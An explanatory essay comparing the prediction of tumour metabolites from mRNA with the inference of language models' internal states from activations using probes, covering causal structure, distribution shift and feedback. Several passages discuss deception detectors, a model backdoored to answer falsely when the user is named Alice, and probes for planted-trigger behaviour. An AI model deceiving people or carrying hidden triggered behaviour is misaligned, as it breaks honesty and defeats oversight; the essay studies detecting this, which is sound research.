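# Predicting an unmeasured internal layer from its correlates: metabolites from mRNA, and internal states of AI models from activations and outputs

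## What it means to predict a layer that was not measured

Many systems have one level of activity that is easy to record and another, connected to it, that is hard to record. A common solution is to collect cases where both were recorded, learn how the two are related, and then estimate the hard one from the easy one in other cases. Statisticians call this imputation. Cancer biologists use it to estimate the amounts of small molecules in a tumour from the activity of its genes. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something similar when they infer what a model represents, knows or intends from the text it writes or the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

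Here, a "hidden layer" is a level of a system whose values someone wants to know but did not measure. In neural-network engineering, the term instead means any layer between input and output. A "correlate" is a measured quantity that varies with the hidden layer and is used to predict it.

### From gene to metabolite

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for making a protein. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), which a ribosome uses as a template to build the protein. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. An enzyme's activity is the fastest rate at which the enzyme in a given volume of cell could work, while flux is the rate at which material actually passes through the reaction. The materials are metabolites, which are small molecules such as amino acids, sugars and fats. *Integrating Molecular Perspectives* (Godoy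 Sanches, de Melo and colleagues, 2024) puts their mass at 1.5 kilodaltons or less (glucose is about 0.18), compared with more than 2 for a typical protein.

The gene LDHA, for instance, codes for part of an enzyme that converts one metabolite, pyruvate, into another, lactate. To estimate a tumour's lactate level from its LDHA mRNA level, a biologist has to account for every step between the two. *What mRNA Abundances Can Tell us about Metabolism* (Hoppe, 2012) examines these steps one at a time. At each step, one quantity only loosely predicts the next.

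mRNA levels predict protein levels imperfectly, because the amount of a protein also depends on how long its mRNA lasts, how long the protein itself lasts, and how efficiently ribosomes translate the mRNA. Hoppe cites an early study of 106 genes in which mRNA and protein levels correlated at 0.935, but the correlation can fall to 0.1 without the few extremely abundant proteins. That correlation compares different genes within the data. Predicting protein levels for patients requires the correlation across samples for each gene, which measures whether tumours with more of that gene's mRNA also have more of its protein. *In-depth patient-specific analysis of tumor heterogeneity in melanoma brain metastasis* reports this correlation for 7,093 genes, with a median of 0.48 and a statistically significant positive correlation in 29 per cent of the genes.

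The strength of the link between mRNA and protein also varies between tissues. *Activating Cancer Hallmarks through Changes in mRNA/Protein Regulation* compares tumours with normal tissue and finds that this relationship changes across thousands of genes. The paper attributes the changes to real differences in regulation, not only to measurement error.

The next step is from protein to activity. For one enzyme in a fixed environment, the relation is roughly linear, but the slope differs between enzymes by up to nine orders of magnitude, and Hoppe rates this the most variable step in the chain. Most of that spread cancels when comparing the same enzyme in two tumours, leaving the effects of acidity, temperature, activators and inhibitors. Flux is even harder to predict from activity, because reactions share materials. In extreme cases, a cell with more of an enzyme has less flux through that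 enzyme's reaction.

The last step, from flux to metabolite level, is easiest to see with a little algebra. Suppose a cell makes a metabolite at a constant rate $a$ and uses it up at a rate $kZ$, where $Z$ is the amount present and $k$ grows with the amount of the consuming enzyme. The level changes as

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = a - kZ,$$

and it settles at $Z = a/k$. Double the producing enzyme alone, so that $a$ doubles, and the metabolite doubles. Double the consuming enzyme alone and the metabolite halves. Double both and the flux doubles while the metabolite stays exactly where it was. So even in a cell with two reactions and no noise, the correlation between a metabolite and the mRNA of an enzyme that handles it can be positive, negative or zero.

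The mRNA level of a single gene is nearly useless for predicting metabolism, but combinations of many genes carry some information. Hoppe reports a study in which the correlation between fluxes and the mRNA levels of their own enzymes was only 0.07, but rose to 0.8 with a model that took the surrounding reaction network into account. Hoppe found a similar pattern in experiments that measured RNA, protein, flux and metabolites side by side. Overall correlations between neighbouring layers were low, but for selected pathways the changes in RNA and protein nearly always agreed with the changes in flux and metabolites.

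### Why mRNA is cheap to measure and metabolites are not

All mRNA molecules are made of the same four chemical building blocks, so one procedure can read every gene's mRNA at once. When Hoppe wrote in 2012, biologists could take a complete quantitative snapshot of RNA but not of the other layers. Protein measurement has improved a lot since then, judging by the melanoma study's coverage of 7,093 genes, but *Prediction of Metabolic Profiles from Transcriptomics Data in Human Cancer Cell Lines* still describes it as more expensive, less standardised and less widespread than mRNA measurement.

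Metabolites are not built from a shared set of chemical units. According to *Metabolomics in Thoracic Oncology from Biomarker Discovery to Therapeutic Targeting*, their concentrations range from millimolar to picomolar, a factor of a billion, and no single instrument captures them all. They also change within seconds of sampling, so a surgical team has to flash-freeze the tissue almost immediately. Most laboratories then use mass spectrometry, which ultimately produces a count of ions, as Freeman, Jaro and colleagues (2022) note in *MIRTH*. In most studies, researchers can use that count to compare a metabolite's abundance across samples in the same batch, but not to determine its absolute amount.

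The main obstacle to measuring metabolites is probably a shortage of tissue that was frozen soon enough, rather than the laboratory fee. UT Southwestern's *Metabolomics Fees for UTSW Customers* lists 140 dollars a sample for relative levels of up to 381 metabolites, and twice that for academics from elsewhere. The Cancer Genome Atlas, the large American project that profiled thousands of tumours, did not measure metabolites. *A multimodal atlas of tumour metabolism reveals the architecture of gene–metabolite covariation* combines 15 smaller datasets in which researchers measured both layers, for a total of 988 samples, more than 40,000 distinct transcripts (RNA copies of genes) and almost 2,500 metabolites.

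Even those totals overstate metabolite coverage, because different laboratories detect different metabolites. Xie, Tansey and Reznik (2025) pooled four kidney-cancer datasets in *UnitedMet harnesses RNA–metabolite covariation to impute metabolite levels in clinical samples*. The four datasets had 20,171 genes in common, but shared only 86 of the 1,148 metabolites that appeared in at least one of them.

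### From token to text

A language model starts from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, write the standard layer as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, with $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$:

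$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part (Attn) moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information from a noun earlier in the sentence. The other part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

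After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens were possible and their logits were 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

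A language model turns tokens into activations, activations into logits, and logits into text. Every step before the choice of token is deterministic, so anyone with the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the input can compute every activation. The note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists this as an advantage over studying brains, because researchers can record the response of every neuron in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like, with no lab work.

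However, people usually want to know about an internal state rather than the activations themselves. An internal state is a property they attribute to the computation, such as what the model represents as true or what goal it is following. No entry in the activation vector is labeled with this property, so somebody has to infer it.

### Learning from paired data

Let $X$ be the correlate and $Z$ the hidden layer. Paired data are samples $(X_1, Z_1), \dots, (X_n, Z_n)$ for which both are known. A learning procedure uses these samples to choose a function $f$ that brings $f(X_i)$ close to $Z_i$, and the analyst then reports $f(X)$ for samples where $Z$ is missing. UnitedMet, a statistical method by Xie and colleagues, works this way, taking "reference" datasets with both RNA and metabolites and "target" datasets with only RNA, and predicting the missing metabolite levels.

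Under squared error, the best possible prediction for a given $X$ is the average of $Z$ among all cases with that $X$, written $E[Z \mid X]$. No $f$ can predict the remaining variation around that average. For example, two tumours with identical mRNA can differ in lactate because their blood supply differs, and no amount of extra RNA data will distinguish them.

For language models the usual $f$ is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled property from activations. In the linear version the prediction is $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is an activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $g$ converts the raw score into an output such as a probability. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a network trained to play the board game Othello. Here $X$ is the network's activation vector and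 $Z$ is whether a black tile sits on square e4. The rules of the game determine $Z$ for every position, so researchers can generate labels automatically, and the probe could tell the two cases apart.

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model causally uses it, meaning that the model's behaviour would change if the represented information changed. Barez and colleagues note that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that later processing doesn't use. A large enough probe can also succeed by learning to compute the property itself. The survey recommends a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones provides very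 little evidence about the model.

### Three uses of the same predictor

How much to trust $f(X)$ depends a great deal on where the new $X$ came from.

The easiest case is predicting $Z$ in more samples of the same kind. Researchers can imitate it by hiding $Z$ in a random part of their data. Xie and colleagues did this with isotope tracing, in which scientists feed cells or patients a nutrient containing heavy carbon atoms and track where the atoms go. They hid the tracing results for half the samples in a dataset and predicted them from the other half. The reason $X$ and $Z$ are correlated doesn't matter for this use, as long as the correlation holds in the new samples.

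Samples of a new kind (another hospital, another cancer, another sort of conversation) bring distribution shift, which can take two forms. The new samples may contain more of some values of $X$ than the old ones did, in which case $f$ is still right wherever it had enough training data. Or the relation between $X$ and $Z$ may have changed, which is worse because $f$ is then wrong even on inputs similar to the training data. The change in mRNA–protein correlation between normal tissue and tumour is a shift of the second kind. Testing a predictor on a new kind of sample requires holding out a whole dataset, as Xie and colleagues did when they trained on three of their kidney-cancer datasets and predicted the fourth.

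The same worry applies to lie detectors for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. A probe could learn to detect this behavior, but it might not respond to a model that works out for itself that a false statement serves its purposes. The Alice model may only be carrying out a reflex, and the two computations may have little in common.

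$f$ may also be applied to samples taken after an intervention. Suppose $f$ has learned that high LDHA mRNA goes with high lactate in untreated tumours. A drug that blocks the LDHA enzyme reduces lactate production without necessarily changing the mRNA, so $f$ would still predict high lactate. This error could occur even if $f$ had been trained on plentiful data from untreated tumours and was very accurate on held-out samples. The equivalent intervention in a language model is overwriting an activation or training the model further. Whether $f$ stays accurate after an intervention depends on which quantities causally affect which others.

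### Three ways of keeping score

Spearman correlation compares orderings. Rank the samples by measured value, rank them again by predicted value, and with $d$ for the difference between a sample's two ranks (and no ties), compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

$R^2$ compares values. It divides the predictor's total squared error by the squared error of someone who always guesses the average, and subtracts the result from 1. Perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Here are two invented predictors for five tumours:

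| Tumour | Measured level | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Spearman** | | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **$R^2$** | | 0.8 | −11.5 |

Predictor A swaps two tumours and is otherwise exact. Predictor B gets the order perfectly right and is 10 units too high every time, which makes it far worse than guessing the average. (Some papers use "$R^2$" for the square of the ordinary, or Pearson, correlation, which forgives a constant offset and would give B a perfect 1. That version has its own trouble with uneven spacing: predictions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 for these tumours still have a Spearman correlation of 1, but a squared Pearson correlation of about 0.53.)

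It is reasonable to prefer ranks for metabolites when the instrument reports only relative abundance, because absolute values from two laboratories are then not comparable. UnitedMet therefore converts everything to ranks within each dataset. However, a doctor cannot use a good Spearman score to determine whether a patient's level is above some threshold. The choice of measure also affects how older results look. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier regression method with a median $R^2$ of 0, so for at least half the metabolites it did no better than guessing the average. Beating the average is a stricter test than predicting the order better than chance.

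When $Z$ is a yes-or-no label, researchers mostly report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a detector gives two deceptive answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

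AUROC also measures only ranking, and it ignores how rare the positives are. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, a detector that catches 9 of them and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest would have a very high AUROC, but only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms would be real. The score also depends on how hard the test cases are. Barez and colleagues describe a probe with an AUROC above 0.99 for detecting when a planted trigger had set off a model's hidden behaviour. Its developers attributed this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many different directions would have separated them.

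### Where the comparison fails

"Unmeasured" means different things in the two fields. The metabolites of an archived tumour are unmeasured because nobody ran the assay, and often it is no longer possible to. With a language model, the word covers two situations. In the first, an outside user of a commercial model cannot access the activations, because the company keeps the weights and shows only text and sometimes a few probabilities. In the second, someone has recorded every activation but has no label for the property of interest, and more measurement would not provide one.

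Chalmers connects this with a problem from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how, given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, we could "solve for the rest", meaning what Karl believes, desires and means. Someone who has a model's weights and inputs faces the same problem, because they have all the facts about the computation but still have to work out what the model believes, desires and means.

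This kind of prediction is easier for a language model than for a tumour in two ways. A tumour's lactate is not a function of its mRNA, so some spread around $E[Z \mid X]$ would remain however many tumours were measured. If a model's internal state is simply a property of the computation, then the full set of activations determines it, and the only remaining problem is to find the right $f$. Researchers can also run a network on millions of inputs, whereas the tumour atlas had 988 samples after years of work by many groups.

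A piece of tumour contains a definite number of lactate molecules whether or not anyone counts them, so $Z$ has a true value even if the measurement is noisy and only relative. It is much less clear that $Z$ has a true value when it is "what the model believes". Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. On that view, several descriptions may predict equally well, with no deeper fact that makes one of them correct. In their example, a person has left a keycard at home, and there may be no fact about whether the person believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket.

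Philosophers who think a belief needs an explicit internal representation would disagree, because in their view the activations either contain that representation or don't. But they still face a practical problem, which Smith and colleagues describe. Researchers can assume that an animal wants food and safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. Its beliefs also shift with the wording of the prompt, and a model that says false things may only be playing a role it inferred from the prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers currently lack the confidently labelled examples of deception and honesty they would need to test a deception detector.

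This doubt does not apply equally to every internal state. Whether a network's activations encode a black tile on e4 is about as well defined as a lactate level, and much easier to check. Chalmers notes that a probe needs labels from someone who already knows the truth, which is possible for board games and invented miniature worlds but much harder in realistic cases. Strategic deception is one of the harder cases. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents, might give firmer evidence, because an action can contradict what the model has said.

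## When a correlation between two layers survives a change

The reason the correlate $X$ and the hidden layer $Z$ vary together determines which changes a predictor can stay accurate through, and accuracy on held-out samples does not show that reason.

### Which distribution changes

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of three distributions changes: $P(X)$, the distribution of the correlate $X$; $P(Z)$, the distribution of the hidden layer $Z$; or $P(Z \mid X)$, the distribution of $Z$ among cases with the same $X$.

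| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Z \mid X)$ | A hospital treats more tumours with high LDHA mRNA, but lactate at any given mRNA level is as before |
| Label shift | $P(Z)$ | $P(X \mid Z)$ | High-lactate tumours are rarer, but their mRNA looks the same as before |
| Concept shift | $P(Z \mid X)$ | $P(X)$, in the strict definition | A drug blocks the LDHA enzyme, so the same mRNA goes with less lactate |

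The strict definition comes from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which calls label shift "prior probability shift". Other papers use "concept shift" for any change in $P(Z \mid X)$, which is a bit confusing because label shift normally changes $P(Z \mid X)$ too.

Label shift is fairly easy to correct. Suppose half the tumours in a training set have high lactate, and an mRNA test is positive for 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others. Four out of five positive tests are then correct. At a hospital where only 10 per cent of tumours have high lactate, every 100 tests produce 8 correct positives and 18 false ones, so only 31 per cent of positives are correct. The hospital can estimate that 10 per cent share without measuring any lactate. If $p$ is the share of high-lactate tumours, the share of positive tests is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$. The hospital observes 0.26,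 which gives $p = 0.1$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) generalises this method and shows that it works even when the predictor is biased or inaccurate.

The repair assumes that $P(X \mid Z)$ is unchanged. If positive tests are rarer only because the hospital uses a different mRNA assay, the same algebra still produces a value for $p$, but it is wrong.

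Concept shift is harder to deal with. The review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes that neither standard transfer learning nor conventional domain adaptation can guarantee good predictions when $P(Z \mid X)$ changes. Someone who has only $X$ from the new population also often can't tell which kind of shift has occurred. For example, a fall in the number of high-LDHA tumours fits covariate shift and label shift equally well.

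### Three structures behind one correlation

Here are three ways in which $X$ and $Z$ could be related:

$$
\begin{aligned}
X \text{ causes } Z: &\quad Z = 0.5X + N \\
Z \text{ causes } X: &\quad X = 0.5Z + N \\
C \text{ causes both}: &\quad X = C + N_X, \quad Z = C + N_Z
\end{aligned}
$$

All the quantities follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred on 0, and the noise terms are independent of everything else on the right-hand side. When one layer causes the other, let the cause have variance 2 and the noise $N$ variance 1.5, so the effect has variance $0.5^2 \times 2 + 1.5 = 2$ and their covariance is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. When $C$ causes both, let $C$ and the two noise terms each have variance 1, so $X$ and $Z$ each have variance $1 + 1 = 2$. Their covariance is the variance of $C$, which is again 1.

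Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the three structures produce the same joint distribution of $X$ and $Z$, and no number of paired samples can distinguish them. In all three, the best predictor is $f(X) = 0.5X$, where the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of $X$.

Suppose someone raises one of the quantities by 2 from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Each table cell gives the change in the prediction, then the true change in $Z$.

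| Outside change | $X$ causes $Z$ | $Z$ causes $X$ | $C$ causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $X$ by 2 | 1, true 1 | 1, true 0 | 1, true 0 |
| Raise $Z$ by 2 | 0, true 2 | 0.5, true 2 | 0, true 2 |
| Raise $C$ by 2 | | | 1, true 2 |

When someone raises $X$ by 2, the prediction always rises by 1, because $f$ depends only on $X$. That prediction is correct only if $X$ causes $Z$. When someone raises $Z$ by 2, the prediction can change only if $Z$ affects $X$. Even then, $X$ rises by just 1 and the prediction by 0.5, a quarter of the true change. Raising the common cause moves both layers by 2, but the prediction rises by only 1. The slope of 0.5 was right for the original population because half the variation in $X$ was noise unrelated to $Z$. It is too low here because this change in $X$ contains no noise.

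All three structures are plausible for mRNA and metabolites. More mRNA for an enzyme can lead to more of the enzyme's product. Metabolites can also affect mRNA. For example, cells that run short of cholesterol transcribe more of the genes for making it. Low oxygen increases both LDHA transcription and lactate production, and its effect on lactate comes partly through enzymes other than the one LDHA encodes.

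For a language model, let $X$ be the probe's score, which measures how far an activation vector points in the direction the probe has learned, and let $Z$ be whether the model treats a claim as true. Pushing the activations in that direction will raise $X$ by construction, but if the topic of the prompt was driving both $X$ and $Z$, then $Z$ will not change. Conversely, further training could change which claims the model treats as true through parts of the activations that the probe ignores, and $X$ would then stay the same.

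### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue that the direction of causation affects which changes in the data a predictor can withstand. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause, so if that distribution changes, there is no particular reason to expect the mechanism to change too.

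Suppose $X$ causes $Z$. A change in $P(X)$ leaves $P(Z \mid X)$ alone, so the result is covariate shift and the old relation still holds, although the fitted predictor may be poor where it had little training data. If $Z$ causes $X$, a change in $P(Z)$ produces label shift. With a star for the new population, the predictor has to be rebuilt with Bayes' rule:

$$P^*(Z \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Z)\,P^*(Z)}{P^*(X)}.$$

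In the Gaussian example where $Z$ causes $X$, suppose the average $Z$ is 2 in the new population instead of 0. The average $X$ is then 1, and the best predictor is $1.5 + 0.5X$. The old predictor's estimates are 1.5 lower for every sample.

Predicting a cause from its effect is common in machine learning. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwriting recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image that the software classifies. Inferring a language model's goal from its text has the same structure, if the goal produced the text. A probe on activations is usually closer to the common-cause case. In the Othello network, for instance, the sequence of moves determines both the true position of the tiles and the network's activations.

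The argument can also be tested with samples in which only $X$ is available. If $X$ causes $Z$, $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Z \mid X)$, so adding these samples to the training data should not help. It might help if $Z$ causes $X$ or if something else causes both. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published results. They judged that the target caused some of the predictors in seven of 31 regression datasets, and the extra samples reduced the error in all seven ($p = 0.0156$, the smallest value this two-sided test can give with seven datasets). In nine datasets where the predictors caused the target, the extra samples usually helped little ($p = 0.65$).

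This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Classifying the datasets required judgement, and a test on nine datasets could easily miss a small benefit. Still, the result is relevant to how we use the many archived tumours that have mRNA data but no metabolite data. To the extent that mRNA simply causes metabolite levels, those tumours cannot do much to improve a predictor's estimate of the link.

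### Carrying a result to a new population

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) studies when a result from one population can be used in another, a property the paper calls transportability. Its main example is a treatment that researchers test in a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger patients and 30 in older ones. If Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, the average effect there is 20 points. If 80 per cent of New York's patients are older, the effect there should be $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 30 = 26$ points.

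In general, with $a$ for age, $y$ for the outcome and $do(x)$ for setting the treatment to $x$ by intervention,

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_a P(y \mid do(x), a)\,P^*(a).$$

This ordinary reweighting assumes that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. The assumption can fail if the researchers replace age with something correlated with it. Suppose they recorded each person's language proficiency instead, and the two cities differ in proficiency. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the effect in New York is 20 points, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If proficiency differs because the ages do, some correction is necessary, but the recorded data can be identical in both cases.

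Making the right choice requires knowing which mechanism differs between the cities. Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge with a selection diagram, a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and an extra marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. The analyst assumes that unmarked variables have the same mechanism in both, so the study population is no help if every variable is marked. Given the diagram, a set of algebraic rules determines whether the result can be transported and, if so, what formula to use.

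The trial example concerns the effect of a treatment, but an earlier paper, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, applies the same idea to prediction. In one of its examples, an analyst can update a classifier for a new population without measuring either the classifier's input or its target there. A biological version might go like this. Age ($b$) affects diet ($a$), diet affects a metabolite ($z$), and the metabolite and age both affect an mRNA level ($x$). In another country, people of a given age eat differently, and everything else works the same way. Then

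$$P^*(x, z, a, b) = P(x \mid z, b)\,P(z \mid a)\,P(b)\,P^*(a \mid b).$$

Only the last factor has to be estimated in the new country, and a survey of age and diet is enough for that. The other three come from the original paired study. Summing over $a$ and $b$ gives the joint distribution of mRNA and metabolite in the new country, which determines the correct predictor.

However, the result depends on the diagram being correct. Suppose $X$ causes $Z$, and the mechanism producing $Z$ differs in the new population, so that $Z = -0.5X + N$ instead of $0.5X + N$. Measurements of $X$ would look the same as before, and only measuring $Z$, or something that $Z$ affects, would reveal the reversal. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires more background knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) continues this work by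 using selection diagrams to assess a given classifier's average loss in a population where nobody has tested it.

In a language model with fixed weights, the prompt determines the activations, so that part of the diagram is certain. A probe on those activations may still be unstable. If the prompt determines both the activations and the property of interest, a different mix of prompts can change $P(Z \mid X)$ even when the weights stay the same. Further training is a second source of change, because it alters the mechanism that produces the activations.

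### Looking for relations that stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim start from causal knowledge and deduce what will carry over. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) instead looks for a relation that stays the same across several populations or experiments, called environments, and uses it to infer the causes.

In the Gaussian example, suppose a second environment adds outside noise with variance 6 to $X$, raising its variance from 2 to 8. If $X$ causes $Z$, the covariance rises to $0.5 \times 8 = 4$, so the slope is still $4/8 = 0.5$. The leftover variance around the prediction is also unchanged, at 1.5. But if $Z$ causes $X$, or $C$ causes both, the new noise does not affect $Z$, so the covariance stays at 1 and the slope drops to $1/8$. A researcher with paired samples from both environments could tell the first case from the other two by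 comparing the slopes.

When there are many candidate predictors, Peters and colleagues test every subset of them to see whether one regression, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors, fits all the environments. They report only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the model's assumptions hold and each test has a 5 per cent error rate, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every variable they report is a direct cause.

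With a single environment, the method identifies no causes, because even the empty set of predictors passes the test. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes that are identifiable in principle. For linear Gaussian systems, Peters and colleagues prove that intervening separately on every variable except the target is enough to identify all of the target's direct causes. In some systems, a single intervention on the right variable is enough.

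They also tried the method on yeast, using mRNA levels for 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They looked for pairs in which one gene affects another's mRNA, leaving out the strain that lacked the proposed cause so that they could use it to check the answer. Of the eight proposed pairs that they could check, six were correct, whereas random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time. Only one of the eight pairs with the strongest correlations in normal yeast was correct. When they loosened the requirement for how well the model had to fit, the method proposed 21 pairs, of which only nine were correct. Eight pairs is also few for so many genes, and the experiment did not test a link between two layers, because both the predictor and the target were mRNA levels.

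The most awkward requirement for predicting metabolites is that no environment may interfere directly with the target, $Z$. The kidney-cancer datasets that Xie and colleagues pooled are hard to use as environments because each laboratory measured metabolites on its own relative scale, and a difference in how laboratories measure $Z$ can look just like a change in how tumours produce it. A predictor limited to the causes of $Z$ will also often be less accurate in the original population, because it ignores the effects of $Z$, which may be very informative there, but it is more stable elsewhere.

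### Mixed samples

A piece of tumour contains cancer cells, immune cells, blood vessels and other tissue, and standard mRNA measurements average over all of them. Suppose a sample contains two types of cell. Cells of type A have $X = 10$ and $Z = 8$, and cells of type B have $X = 2$ and $Z = 2$. Within each type there is no link between the two, so altering $X$ in a cell does nothing to $Z$. If a share $s$ of the sample is type A, the measured averages are

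$$X = 2 + 8s, \qquad Z = 2 + 6s.$$

| Share of type A | $X$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 75% | 8 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 8 |

Every sample lies exactly on the line $Z = 0.5 + 0.75X$, so the correlation is 1, and the predictor would be exactly right on any held-out mixture of these cells. But if a drug halves $X$ in type A cells, a pure sample of them will have $X = 5$. The predicted $Z$ is then 4.25, while the true value is still 8. A third type of cell could also make the predictions wrong, even without a drug.

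This is another case of a common cause, here the share of type A cells. The correlation across mixtures can have the opposite sign from the relation inside each cell type. Even if raising $X$ slightly lowered $Z$ in every cell, samples with more type A cells would still have more of both. A biologist can check for this by comparing samples with similar estimated cell shares, or by sorting the cells by type before measuring them.

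The same thing can happen with activations in two ways. First, some probes use the mean activation over a whole passage, and if the passage mixes ordinary prose with code, the mean depends on how much there is of each. Second, the choice of training examples can have the same effect. Suppose most of the deceptive examples come from role-play and most of the honest ones from encyclopaedia articles. A probe could perform very well by detecting role-play, even if its output had no relation to deception within either kind of text. Testing on a random held-out portion of the same data would not reveal the problem, since it would contain the same mixture. Researchers could reveal it by calculating the AUROC separately for role-play and for articles.

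### Feedback that removes the correlation

A strong causal link can also leave almost no correlation if the system regulates the affected quantity, as Kennaway (2015) shows in *When causation does not imply correlation*. A thermostat is the usual example, and cells regulate many metabolites too.

Let $R$ be the level at which a regulator tries to hold the metabolite, and let $D$ be everything else that affects the metabolite, such as supply from the blood. Written for production $X$ and metabolite level $Z$, Kennaway's simplest system is

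$$\frac{dX}{dt} = k(R - Z), \qquad Z = X + D.$$

Production increases when $Z$ is below $R$ and decreases when $Z$ is above $R$. Suppose $R = 5$. If outside supply is 1, production settles at 4. If supply is 3, production settles at 2. $Z$ is 5 in both cases, so it has no correlation with $X$, even though each extra unit of production adds one unit to $Z$.

Kennaway simulated this system with a fast regulator and a slowly drifting $D$. The correlation between $X$ and $Z$, which are directly causally linked, was 0.002. The strongest correlation, −0.999, was between $X$ and $D$, which have no direct causal link, and more data would not have changed this pattern.

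A predictor trained on such data would learn to guess $R$ every time. The guess would be fairly close, since $Z$ varied only about one twenty-third as much as $D$. But the predictor would have an $R^2$ of about 0, and it would be badly wrong if a mutation or a drug disabled the regulator. It is also hard to improve by measuring more variables. When Kennaway split $D$ into an observed part with 90 per cent of its variance and an unobserved remainder, the sum of $X$ and the observed part had a correlation of only 0.132 with $Z$, because the unobserved part was much larger than the remaining fluctuations in $Z$.

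The correlation also depends on what varies in the population. When Kennaway let $R$ vary as much as $D$ in another simulation, the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ rose to 0.718. By the same reasoning, a gene could be a useful predictor of a metabolite among patients whose cells maintain different levels of it, but useless among patients whose cells all maintain the same level, even if the biochemistry is the same in both groups.

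The timing of measurements can also matter. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) analyses systems in which a quantity responds to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. Samples taken after the return can mislead algorithms that infer causes from correlations, and the paper suggests this may affect a widely used dataset on protein signalling. Frequent measurements soon after a change can reveal the response, but they are not a complete solution, because Kennaway found that production and level remained uncorrelated even when the disturbances were much faster than the regulator.

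Interventions on regulated systems can also mislead. If a researcher adds some of the metabolite from outside, production falls and $Z$ barely changes, which could look like evidence that the supply of the metabolite has no effect on its level. Kennaway compares this to placing a candle near a room's thermostat, which makes the rest of the room colder because the heating turns down. An intervention strong enough to overwhelm the regulator does change $Z$, but it also puts the system in a state from which we may learn little about its normal operation. If something that ought to change $Z$ doesn't, a regulator is a likely explanation, and the next step is to look for whatever changed to compensate.

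Language models compensate in a related way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled one layer's attention heads (the parallel units in its attention part), a later layer appeared to take over their function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B, a small open model. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the correct next token. Without compensation, replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated input should reduce the logit by about 2. If the logit falls by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. The paper found compensation for many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

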